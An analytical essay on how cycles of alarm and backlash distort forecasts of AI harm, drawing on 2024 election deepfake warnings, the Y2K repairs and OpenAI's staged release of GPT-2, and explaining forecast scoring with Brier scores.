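# How cycles of alarm and backlash distort forecasts of AI harm

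## What a forecast of harm is and how it can fail

For years, people have publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause serious harm. Some warnings are about harms in a single election season, such as fake recordings of candidates, and others are about mass unemployment or human extinction. A forecast of AI harm is an estimate of how likely such an event is, and governments, companies and voters use these forecasts to decide what to guard against. People on both sides of the argument often describe a cycle in which someone raises an alarm, the harm doesn't arrive when predicted, a backlash follows against whoever raised the alarm, and then a new alarm begins. Such a cycle could make forecasts too high during the alarm and too low during the backlash.

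The 2024 US presidential election is a compact example of alarm followed by backlash. In December 2023 Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and professor emeritus at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation" and was "completely terrified" (Fortune, 2023). Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are audio, images or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The next month thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a fake President Biden told Democrats not to vote in the primary (Michigan Public, 2024). In Newsweek's *Sabotage that never happened*, Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech-industry coalition, called that robocall AI's biggest appearance in the primaries and mocked the "doomsayers" and their "AIpocalypse". After the November vote, PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* concluded that the expected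 surge of AI misinformation had never come. In September 2026, Norden and Harris (2026) warned about that year's midterms in *The Second AI Election*, reporting tests in which the election safeguards of six popular AI models proved easy to bypass. The Associated Press had also quoted Norden in its 2023 story.

### Three claims inside the cycle

The word "cycle" runs together three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

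- **Overstatement:** public warnings make near-term harm out to be likelier or larger than it turns out to be.
- **Dismissal:** a quiet outcome makes people discount later warnings.
- **Misses:** because they discount those warnings, people judge some harm unlikely and it then arrives.

To test whether warnings were overstated, somebody has to collect those made before a date and count what happened by that date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* did only the counting, for 2024, and compared the result with a World Economic Forum claim that AI-distorted information "could destabilize societies". The researchers had earlier predicted that there would be no misinformation apocalypse, which is to their credit but also meant they had a thesis to defend when they counted. A count also covers only the fakes that came to light. In Tech Brew's *What happened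 to the AI election* (2024), a researcher named Stockwell reported "a lack of evidence" that AI had measurably affected any election result, while Harris, the co-author of the 2026 warning, said a full account might never exist unless governments made the platforms cooperate. The choice of warnings matters as much as the count, because calm predictions rarely make headlines and anyone who samples headlines will find overstatement.

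Dismissal happens in an audience, so quotations from critics are poor evidence of it. The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, answered talk of a 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade with a list of earlier prophecies of doom that failed. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, wrote of past AI warnings that "None of that has come to pass." Both writers argue from past warnings that were not followed by the predicted harm, but either may have been just as sceptical before those outcomes. Experiments can provide better evidence if researchers show a false alarm to one group but not another, then compare how each responds to the next warning. Field records of how people react to repeated alarms also help, as do surveys that ask the public the same question every year.

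People should lower their estimates somewhat when less harm occurs than they forecast. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* quotes the BBC as conceding, after Britain's July 2024 vote, that "in the end it wasn't a deepfake election". The BBC's journalists may simply have been learning from what they saw. The cycle of alarm and backlash requires people to change their estimates by more than the evidence justifies.

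The claim about misses is the hardest to establish. It needs low estimates recorded before a harm arrived, and some sign that earlier false alarms made those estimates low. Forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities on dated questions and organisers score them, can supply the estimates but seldom reveal the reasons for them. People can also underrate AI for reasons unrelated to false alarms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AI that matches people at most economically valuable work. An expert whose date was too late may just have extrapolated badly. Past cases can show mockery followed by neglect and then harm, but a single case can be explained in more than one way.

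### Warnings and forecasts

A harm forecast gives the probability that a specified harm will happen by a specified date. In practice, a scorer needs to know the event, its size, the date, the probability, and any condition the forecast depends on. A warning such as "This could be catastrophic" draws attention to a danger, but no outcome contradicts it.

Etzioni's forecast of December 2023 is too vague to be proved right or wrong. "I expect a tsunami of misinformation," he said. "I can't prove that. I hope to be proven wrong." A tsunami has no defined size, so a scorer cannot tell whether 78 deepfakes amount to one. "Expect" suggests better than even odds, which could mean anything from 51 to 99 percent. He gave no date, so a scorer has to infer one from the subject of the story, the 2024 campaign. He also did not say whether the misinformation had to be made by AI, though that was the context,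 and the answer changes the verdict. PolitiFact found that viral misinformation about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines played a major role in 2024, even though the avalanche of AI misinformation did not come. Etzioni was roughly right if every kind of misinformation counts, but wrong if only deepfakes do.

Etzioni was talking to a reporter and was candid about having no proof, but the other predictions in the story are no easier to score. "You could see a run on the banks," he said, and "could" holds for anything with a probability above zero. Bret Schafer of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a group that tracks misinformation, did offer a condition and a rough probability. If a campaign convinced a large enough share of Americans that the results were false, he said, the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol would "probably look like a warm-up act". He gave no figure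 for "large enough", so nobody can check whether his condition held. The nearest thing to a forecast came from Farid, a specialist in digital forensics. Michigan Public reported his "nightmare situation" of a bombshell fake on the day before the election, election day or the day after, which specifies an event and a three-day window but no probability.

A scorable version of the same fear might read, with invented numbers, "If Congress passes no new law on deepfakes by July 2024, there is a 15 percent chance that between 1 September and 5 November an AI-made clip of a presidential candidate passes ten million views on one platform before that platform labels or removes it." Few reporters would print such a dull sentence, but two people who disagree about AI could agree on whether it came true, provided the platform publishes its view counts. If Congress does pass a law, the forecast is not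 scored because its condition was not met.

Writing the event down also makes a forecaster choose between predicting that a technology will arrive and predicting that it will cause the harm people fear. In October 2026 Etzioni (2026) wrote in *Etzioni on AI* that the AI political ads he had predicted were now here, though they were coming from American campaigns, not foreign operatives. The headline put the spending at $137 million. A month later, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported on the results. On that evidence, a forecast that AI ads would be widely used came true, but a forecast that they would change votes did not. A forecast that AI would affect the midterms would have been vague enough for its author to call it right and a critic to call it wrong.

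### False alarms, misses and warnings that defeat themselves

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that does not occur. A miss is a harm, or a capability that leads to one, that occurs after people judged it unlikely. Both terms describe the outcome, not whether the estimate was sensible at the time, which the scoring rules discussed later address.

A warning can be self-defeating if it prompts action that prevents the harm, because it then looks wrong afterwards. Writers also call this the prevention paradox or the preparedness paradox. Frazier (2025) argued along these lines that AI labs and public policies had helped to safeguard the 2024 elections. Among the measures taken, PolitiFact listed an "AI toolkit" from the federal agency that supports election administrators, and state web pages that taught voters to identify AI-generated content. Even Kovacevich, who mocked the doomsayers,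 gave the platforms' crackdowns on deepfakes as one reason the primaries went fine.

That concession weakens Kovacevich's mockery, since some of those crackdowns may have been a response to the people he mocked. But it doesn't prove them right, because he also credited the public's long experience of misleading politics and a misinformation takedown that Meta, the owner of Facebook, began in 2021, well before the warnings of late 2023. Almost anyone whose warning doesn't come true can credit some precaution. That explanation is credible only with evidence that the warning prompted the precaution and that the precaution prevented harm that would otherwise have happened.

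Forecasters can reduce the problem beforehand by making conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome under a stated condition such as "if platforms add no safeguards". Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions because a decision-maker who is given only a figure of 20 percent learns little about whether any particular action would change it.

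### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable cases. If courts had annulled three of the last hundred comparable elections, the base rate for annulment would be 3 percent, and a forecaster would need a reason to go far from it. With a new technology, it is hard to decide which cases are comparable. Mueller in effect uses past prophecies of doom as the comparable cases and gets a rate of zero. But a list of failed prophecies can only contain failures, and no living person could ever count more than zero human extinctions. So his list neither refutes nor supports the 10 percent estimate.

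Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 10 percent likely happen about one time in ten. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, so a single forecast can't be well or poorly calibrated.

The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does put a number on each forecast. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

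(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who assigns a probability of 0.9 to an event that does not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, while one who assigns it 0.1 scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten separate harms a 10 percent chance, and exactly one happens. Her calibration is perfect. Her squared error is 0.01 for nine of the harms and 0.81 for the other, an average of 0.09. A sceptic who gave all ten harms a probability of zero has an error of 0 for nine and 1 for the other, an average of 0.10. An alarmist who gave each harm a 90 percent chance averages 0.73.

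The alarmist scores badly, but the sceptic comes close to the forecaster. The sceptic scored better in each of the nine quiet cases, 0 against 0.01, so anyone who judged the two straight after each outcome would have favoured the sceptic nine times out of ten. The forecaster does better only over the full set, and then by a hundredth of a point. Luck can hide even that advantage. If ten independent harms each have a true chance of 10 percent, there is about a 35 percent chance that none of them happens, and then the sceptic would have a perfect score.

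A single case in which harm does not occur therefore cannot prove a forecaster wrong. It is almost no evidence against someone who gave harm a 10 percent chance, since that person thought no harm was nine times as likely. It is much stronger evidence against someone who gave 90 percent, but events with a 90 percent chance still fail to happen one time in ten.

The extinction estimate that Mueller and Jones attack comes, according to Jones, from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as intended) at the AI company Anthropic. It has an event, a probability and a horizon of about ten years, which makes it more of a forecast than anything in the 2023 story. If the extinction doesn't happen, nobody can score the estimate before the mid-2030s. Even then, survival would not refute it, because Hubinger himself considers survival far likelier. Sarma and colleagues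 count the lack of resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts whose outcome is already known, among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. Without enough of them, no one can check the calibration of people who make long-range estimates.

A warning can still be worth giving when the harm is improbable. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like that of September 11, 2001 even when they think one unlikely, because being unprepared would be so damaging. The lowest probability that justifies a warning depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how severe the harm would be. If a forecaster urges precautions against harms that she correctly judges to be 10 percent likely, about nine in ten of her warnings will be false alarms, even though none of her forecasts was bad. Stating the probability helps a great deal, because listeners who heard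 only that something terrible was coming can fairly complain when it does not come.

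## Y2K, a warning that was acted on

In the late 1990s governments, consultants and economists warned that computers around the world might fail on 1 January 2000 because of the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, a fault in the way software stored dates. Organisations had spent roughly $200 billion on repairs by that date, and most computers kept working. People still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never much of one to prevent. Y2K is therefore a good test of whether anyone can tell a self-defeating warning from a false alarm.

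### The fault

Computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, such as 65 for 1965. They expected their programs to be out of use long before 2000, but many organisations kept them running. Such a program treats 00 as 1900. If it works out a pensioner's age by subtracting a birth year of 30 from the current year, it gets 69 in 1999 and −30 in 2000. Some programs then stop, while others continue and pass the wrong answer to the next system.

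The fault showed up well before 2000. In 1993, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*, a US missile warning system malfunctioned when testers set its clocks forward to 1 January 2000. Martyn Thomas, a British engineer who led repair work, recalled in the Gulf Times that a tenth of Visa's card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999, so Visa asked banks to stop issuing them.

Software was simple to repair in principle. The New York Review of Books explained before 2000 that programmers had to find and convert every two-digit year, which was tedious because the dates were scattered through millions of lines of code. Embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices, were the bigger unknown. There were tens of billions of them, and John Koskinen, who coordinated the US government's Y2K work, could not find a manufacturer or utility that knew how many depended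 on the date.

### What people predicted

Peter de Jager, a computer consultant, raised the alarm in his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000". He told Columbia Engineering that people laughed at him at first and later called him a fear monger. By 1998 more prominent people were giving warnings. The economist Edward Yardeni told a Senate committee in 1997 that the bug could do serious economic damage, and in *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998) he advised readers to "Prepare for the worst. Hope for the best." The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, judged significant short-term economic damage "likely" but very uncertain. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's special committee on Y2K, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, a range so wide that no outcome within it could have proved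 him wrong.

The consulting firm Gartner made a more specific forecast. The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'* reported its estimate that at least two-thirds of companies in China, Russia and nine other Asian countries would suffer a "mission-critical failure", along with half of Japan's companies and 15 percent of American ones. Nobody seems to have counted such failures afterwards precisely enough to check the forecast exactly, but nothing close to that level of disruption appeared in any of those countries.

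Forecasts became less alarming as the date approached. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent. Koskinen told Congress in November that American power, telephone and payment networks would "make a successful transition", though "not every system will be fixed" (International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999)). E-Commerce Times reported that the UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted many errors with a "moderate" combined effect.

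The public was fairly calm by then too. About a year before the date, a Time/CNN poll cited by Newsday found 59 percent of respondents somewhat or very concerned. In December 1999, Ipsos (1999) asked people in 21 countries what they expected. Among those with an opinion, 8 percent expected serious, widespread disruption, and in the United States only 2 percent did. The questions were different, so the two polls cannot measure a fall in alarm. A critic who quotes Yardeni and a defender who quotes Koskinen can reach opposite verdicts on whether "the experts" overstated Y2K.

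### What it cost

Nobody kept a central record of Y2K spending. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), collected several estimates, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) published its own.

| Estimate | What it covers | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| $8.34 billion | US federal government | Office of Management and Budget |
| $100 billion | US government and business | US Commerce Department |
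| $134 billion | United States | IDC, a market-research firm |
| $150–225 billion | United States | Gartner |
| $200 billion | Private organisations worldwide | International Y2K Cooperation Center |
| $320 billion | Worldwide | IDC |
| $500 billion | Worldwide | A Newsweek journalist |

Koskinen explained one way to arrive at the $200 billion figure in an interview with the US government's International Information Programs, *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). The Commerce Department had estimated American spending at about $100 billion, which he guessed was close to half the world total. He called the earlier forecasts of $300 billion to $600 billion "pretty much guesses". Thomas later credited the Center with an estimate of $300 billion to $500 billion, but its final report gives a different figure. All the totals also mix repairs with upgrades, because many companies used the occasion to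 replace old systems they would have scrapped within two or three years anyway.

### What broke

The Senate committee listed hundreds of problems, most of which people fixed quickly.

- A US military satellite intelligence system failed at its ground station shortly after midnight Greenwich time.
- Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, made $50 million in payments a day late.
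- In Italy, the central court in Bari lost its 1999 data.
- Dialysis machines failed in Egyptian hospitals.
- A boiler pump failed in Russia's far east, leaving 8,900 people without heat.
- Delaware lost the use of 800 slot machines.

The committee could not verify each incident or be sure that Y2K caused it. Some of the problems came from the repairs. In Manatee County, Florida, 20,000 customers got their utility bills a month late after changes meant to fix the bug.

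The list is probably too short, because firms had no reason to publicise a fault they had already repaired. The committee also noted that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the Center, although reliable news services had reported many there. Luck and caution also hid some failures. Umpleby (2001) writes that people shut down a lot of equipment on New Year's Eve and that, by one report, electricity use fell to a third of normal. Some power equipment failed, but demand was so low that the network could make up the loss.

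### The case that the repairs worked

The Senate committee concluded that the spending was necessary and that the risks of doing less were "too dire". Koskinen went further, saying that if nobody had done anything after early 1998, the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and banks could not have worked out accurately what they owed or were owed. His claim cannot be checked against what happened, because people did act after early 1998.

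His better evidence was from Los Angeles County, which had reviewed thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 percent of its "intelligent" ones would have stopped, including those that paid staff and benefits. Programmers give similar accounts on a smaller scale. One who replied to Quiggin in *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years later, had worked on medical laboratory software and found faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. These witnesses knew the systems, but they were judging their own work, and people who have spent four years on a repair rarely conclude that it was unnecessary.

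### The case that the danger was overstated

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, already doubted the warnings in September 1999, when he published an article titled "Y2K bug may never bite". In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that a few critical systems needed repair in advance. He thinks organisations should have fixed the rest only when they failed, as they do with other bugs, an approach he calls "fix on failure".

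His main evidence is that those who did little to prepare also had little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and with months to go its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Britain's Taskforce 2000 told travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year. Yet neither Italy nor the many small firms and schools that had ignored the problem had serious disruption.

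Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available before the rollover. Gartner had expected 35 percent of failures to occur during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000, which implies roughly twice as many in 2000. Since he knew of no failure of a critical system in 1999, his best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The argument is good but slightly overstated. A year with no critical failures is quite possible when the expected number is one or two, and happens about 5 percent of the time even when the expected number is three. The lack of critical failures in 1999 therefore did not rule out five or six in 2000. It did make a worldwide collapse very unlikely, provided that repairs were not the reason for the lack of failures.

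He attributes the spending to managers' incentives. A manager who proposed waiting stood to gain little if he was right and would be blamed if anything broke, and in English-speaking countries lawsuits would follow. A manager who repaired everything risked nothing, because if nothing broke he could always credit the repairs. Umpleby describes the manager of a large Y2K project in Britain who privately expected small effects but did not tell his alarmed bosses, because he needed their support to get the changes made.

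### Why the quiet outcome cannot settle it

Successful repairs and an exaggerated threat would explain the lack of major Y2K failures equally well. In *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, Arthur (2000) told a parable about a town that hires rat preventers at great expense. When no rats come, the town's leaders demand to know what they paid for.

Invented numbers show why a quiet outcome is hard to interpret. Suppose that if the danger was real, serious failures had a 95 percent chance without repairs and a 5 percent chance with them, and that if it was exaggerated, there would be no serious failures either way. Someone who starts at 50 percent for "real" and sees a quiet outcome after repairs should move only to 49 percent. If she sees the same outcome in a country that made no repairs, she should drop to 5 percent. If she thinks there is an even chance that the country's systems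 had in effect been repaired, she should end up at 33 percent. The original warning, "this will fail unless we fix it", can't be scored because people did fix it. Nearly all the information comes from places that did not make repairs, and the dispute is about whether Italy was really one of them.

### Was Italy really unrepaired?

Defenders of the spending offer three explanations for the luck of countries that did little.

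They first point out that some countries depended less on computers. Koskinen said that power and telephone systems in much of the world still ran on manual or analogue controls, which the bug could not affect. Quiggin replies that this is plausible for Vietnam but not for Italy, and that less advanced computer users should have had more of the old software that caused the trouble. The Center's spending index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. So the number of computers cannot explain the gap, though their age and complexity might.

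A late start was also much cheaper than an early one. In 1996 repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Instead it fell to a few pennies because automated tools improved. Early starters had spent a year testing lifts and found that the date did not affect them, so late starters could skip those tests. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much repair work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Some countries set their clocks back, which postponed the problem.

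The third explanation is that countries benefited from repairs made abroad. Many software companies gave away fixes. Motorola said its $225 million Y2K budget paid for help to Asian suppliers and for support that kept paging and radio networks running in Italy, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a January 2000 news report.

Even though the fault was serious, the late start and the inherited repairs explain Italy's experience fairly well. But they don't justify what other countries spent. Quiggin asks why Australia, which spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, did not copy Italy. That would have been sensible for many Australian organisations, but it could not have worked for everybody, because somebody had to build the tools and test the lifts, and the big banks had too much code to leave until 1999.

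IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries and estimated that the world had overspent on Y2K by $66 billion to $76 billion, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug 'hype tax', claim researchers*. Its analysts used Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam to judge what would have happened with less preparation, though these are the countries where low dependence on computers is most plausible. Even so, the estimated waste is less than a quarter of IDC's estimate of total spending.

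### Evidence that can separate prevention from exaggeration

Faults found in testing can help show what repairs prevented, provided that testers record what each fault would have done. The Center complained that too few people asked "So what?" when they heard that a system was not ready. In power and telephone equipment, a "failure" often meant that managers got a wrong report, or none, while the service kept running. Counting every fault as a disaster averted would make almost any repair programme look essential.

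Failures in unrepaired systems are more persuasive evidence, and the Senate list includes some that amount to a natural experiment. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to CyberCash, a program for handling card payments, charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade to its accounting software lost access to its accounts. Other users of those programs had installed the upgrades, so the missing repair is the most likely cause. Both faults were real, but the harm they caused was a nuisance and far from a catastrophe.

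Small firms fit the same pattern. In early 1999 the Senate committee reported that half of small and medium-sized companies had not started work on the problem (*Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999)). After the date change, more than 15 percent of small businesses in France had trouble with finance, personnel or production systems, and about 5 percent of private firms in Britain had a computer failure. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which Koskinen chaired, explained that such firms fix glitches quickly and seldom report them. Quiggin rightly takes this as an admission that fixing systems only after they failed worked for these firms.

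No stock exchange or large bank left its main systems unrepaired, so there is no comparison group for them. The case for repairing them rests on tests like those in Los Angeles County. Organizations could easily have strengthened it by keeping an unrepaired copy of a payroll or settlement system, setting its clock forward, and recording what stopped and how long the repair took. Quiggin found almost no serious peer-reviewed work on how bad the problem was, though in replies under his 2024 post he concedes that it was a big deal for programmers whose critical systems needed correct dates. Overall, there are fairly good grounds for thinking that the repairs prevented serious trouble in large financial and government systems, and that the fears about chips and cascading collapse were wrong.

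### How people remembered it

The backlash began within a day or two. By the first Saturday of 2000, the Associated Press was already reporting, in *Despite early smooth sailing, experts say the bug will still bite*, that some people called the bug an exaggerated threat and a waste of money. Others soon used it against warnings that had nothing to do with computers. A writer in Times Higher Education's *Time to speak up against the doom merchants* grouped it with decades of environmental predictions. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, observed that Australian climate sceptics had mostly gone along with the Y2K repairs, then began citing the bug as a false alarm in mid-January 2000. The quiet outcome apparently changed their view of Y2K and gave them a new argument for the doubts they already had about climate science.

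Phillimore and Davison (2002), in *A precautionary tale*, found a "notable lack of discussion" of whether the money for Y2K was well spent. The usual answer was that it had been worth it "just to be on the safe side". They regard Y2K as an example of the precautionary principle, the idea that one should act against a possible danger before science is certain of it. They were surprised to see the principle applied by corporations and governments that routinely opposed such caution over global warming.

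### How far Y2K resembles AI harms

Y2K shares several features with warnings about AI. The people who understood the danger often earned their living from it, managers had reasons to overstate it, and those who acted could never prove that they had needed to. Late starters also benefited from other people's precautions. Similarly, if platform crackdowns on deepfakes helped protect the 2024 elections, they may have protected voters in countries whose governments did nothing. Those countries would then be a poor comparison group, just as Italy is for Y2K because of Motorola's help.

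But Y2K was a much easier problem than AI harm. It had a fixed date, so people knew when to look for the harm, while a warning that AI will cause mass unemployment or extinction can remain unresolved for decades. The fault was known and could not adapt, whereas a person who makes deepfakes can change methods when a platform blocks one. Y2K also had a known repair, while AI has only partial safeguards, some of which testers have easily bypassed. Finally, an engineer in 1997 could set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail. Researchers can test whether a fake recording fools people in a laboratory, but they cannot hold the same election with and without the fake.

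## GPT-2 in 2019 and the models withheld in 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a little-known AI research lab, announced GPT-2, a program that could write believable paragraphs of text. OpenAI held back the full version for nine months because it worried about misuse. After OpenAI released it, anyone could watch for the harm, whereas the Y2K repairs were permanent and nobody could see what the systems would have done without them. GPT-2 caused very little of that harm, and sceptics have treated the episode as a false alarm ever since. They cited it again in April 2026, when another AI company, Anthropic, withheld a model that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

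### What OpenAI announced

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns from text to predict the next word. If someone types an opening sentence, it continues by predicting one word after another. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it wrote reasonable text about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

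OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, came out on 14 February 2019. It listed useful applications, such as writing assistants and translation, then four malicious ones that OpenAI could imagine: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI withheld the trained model because of its "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and gave researchers a much smaller version instead. It also worried about large language models "being used to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at ...".

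OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and it promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. Its warning was more careful than most, but nobody could have scored it as a harm forecast, because it gave no probability or date for any of the four misuses and indicated their size only with the phrase "at scale".

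### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI published the four sizes of GPT-2 one at a time, from smallest to largest, an approach it called staged release. This gave it time to look for misuse of the smaller versions before it published a larger one.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at that point |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Four misuses it could imagine |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
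| August | 774 million | It had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older articles use those figures.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and by talking to security experts and officials. Some people on the forums discussed misusing the model, but they showed little understanding of machine learning, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted them. If so, publicizing the risk gave some people the idea of misusing GPT-2.

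When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it could not be aware of every threat. Watching forums can reveal amateurs but is a poor way to find governments or sophisticated criminal gangs, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

Unconvincing text does not explain the lack of misuse. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. But a person had picked the samples. In one round the researchers generated 20 articles with each model and kept the three or four most readable. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained the model further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies.

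Solaiman and colleagues found it still difficult to get convincing messages out of GPT-2 consistently without a lot of human oversight. A spammer who has to read 20 drafts to find three good ones saves very little work. That is probably the main reason the forum talk came to nothing.

### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase people remember, "too dangerous to release", does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* described a flurry of media coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed the phrase to OpenAI as a direct quote.

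The phrase fairly summarizes what OpenAI did, since it refused to release the model, citing danger. But it omits OpenAI's doubts and its plan to revisit the decision, and it presents a worry about language models in general as a judgment about GPT-2. OpenAI was partly to blame. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, OpenAI let a few journalists use the full model before publication but did not give academics the same access. One of the resulting headlines was "Brace for the robot apocalypse."

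The two versions imply very different probabilities of serious harm. "Too dangerous to release" suggests it was likely. But a lab might reasonably hold back a model it thought had a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm, because a nine-month delay is a fairly minor burden. Critics who quote the phrase and point out that nothing happened are refuting a stronger claim than the one OpenAI made.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

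The early criticism of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 was not a backlash, because it began before there was any outcome to point to. On 15 February, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the site of the machine-learning group fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model, though its writer would not say whether OpenAI had been wrong. EFF published its criticism the same month. The quiet outcome later gave people who were already doubtful a better argument, much as Y2K did for climate sceptics.

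EFF mainly objected to OpenAI calling its decision "responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means that someone who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and then publishes. EFF pointed out that no maker could issue a fix for believable fake news, and that OpenAI had set no date for full release. It also objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks with no rigorous assessment, and that powerful groups could rebuild the model anyway.

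Most of this criticism holds up. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, accepted part of it in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He recalled that OpenAI tested whether fake news articles were convincing but listed online impersonation as a risk without running any experiment on it. EFF's argument that no period of delay could reduce the risks was weaker, because the nine-month delay did produce something useful, if modest. In that time OpenAI built a detector that identified about 95 percent of the full model's text, though it thought that rate too low for the detector to work on its own.

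Other critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated what the model could do. Clark remembers people calling the release "weird marketing for a trinket". MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers saw a smart precaution, while others saw a publicity stunt. The Cornell results are evidence that GPT-2 was more than a trinket, but its need for constant supervision supports the critics' view.

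OpenAI replied that it was using the release to test a norm for publishing AI research. Biologists and security researchers had long debated when publishing a result might do harm, and OpenAI expected that AI researchers would eventually need to do the same. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model on similar grounds. By November other groups had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer protected anyone, but OpenAI kept to its staged release to give the field a complete test case.

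The trial had mixed results. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington also released their own model in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face held some models back. But a group at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2, partly to show how easy it was to make. Clark suspects that OpenAI's secrecy led to more copies than an ordinary release would have. The Decoder quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate but might set a precedent.

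Most companies later chose to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some researchers still recommended staged release, but gave Stable Diffusion as an example of how it can fail. Stability AI first offered the image generator as a hosted service, and the model leaked 12 days later. People still disagree about how to describe the staged release of GPT-2. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reported that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected to OpenAI's newer account of it.

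### Was the forecast about GPT-2 or about text generators?

OpenAI withheld one model, but its stated reasons were about "large language models" and "systems like GPT-2". Readers can therefore treat the announcement as a forecast about that model or about the whole class, and the two forecasts score differently for accuracy.

| Possible forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People will soon misuse GPT-2 itself on a large scale | OpenAI found no strong evidence by November 2019, and most of the later misuse involved better models | False alarm |
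| People will misuse language models in the four listed ways | All four had happened by June 2024, according to Clark | Correct |
| This misuse will soon do serious damage | It came later and did less damage than Clark had expected | Overstated |

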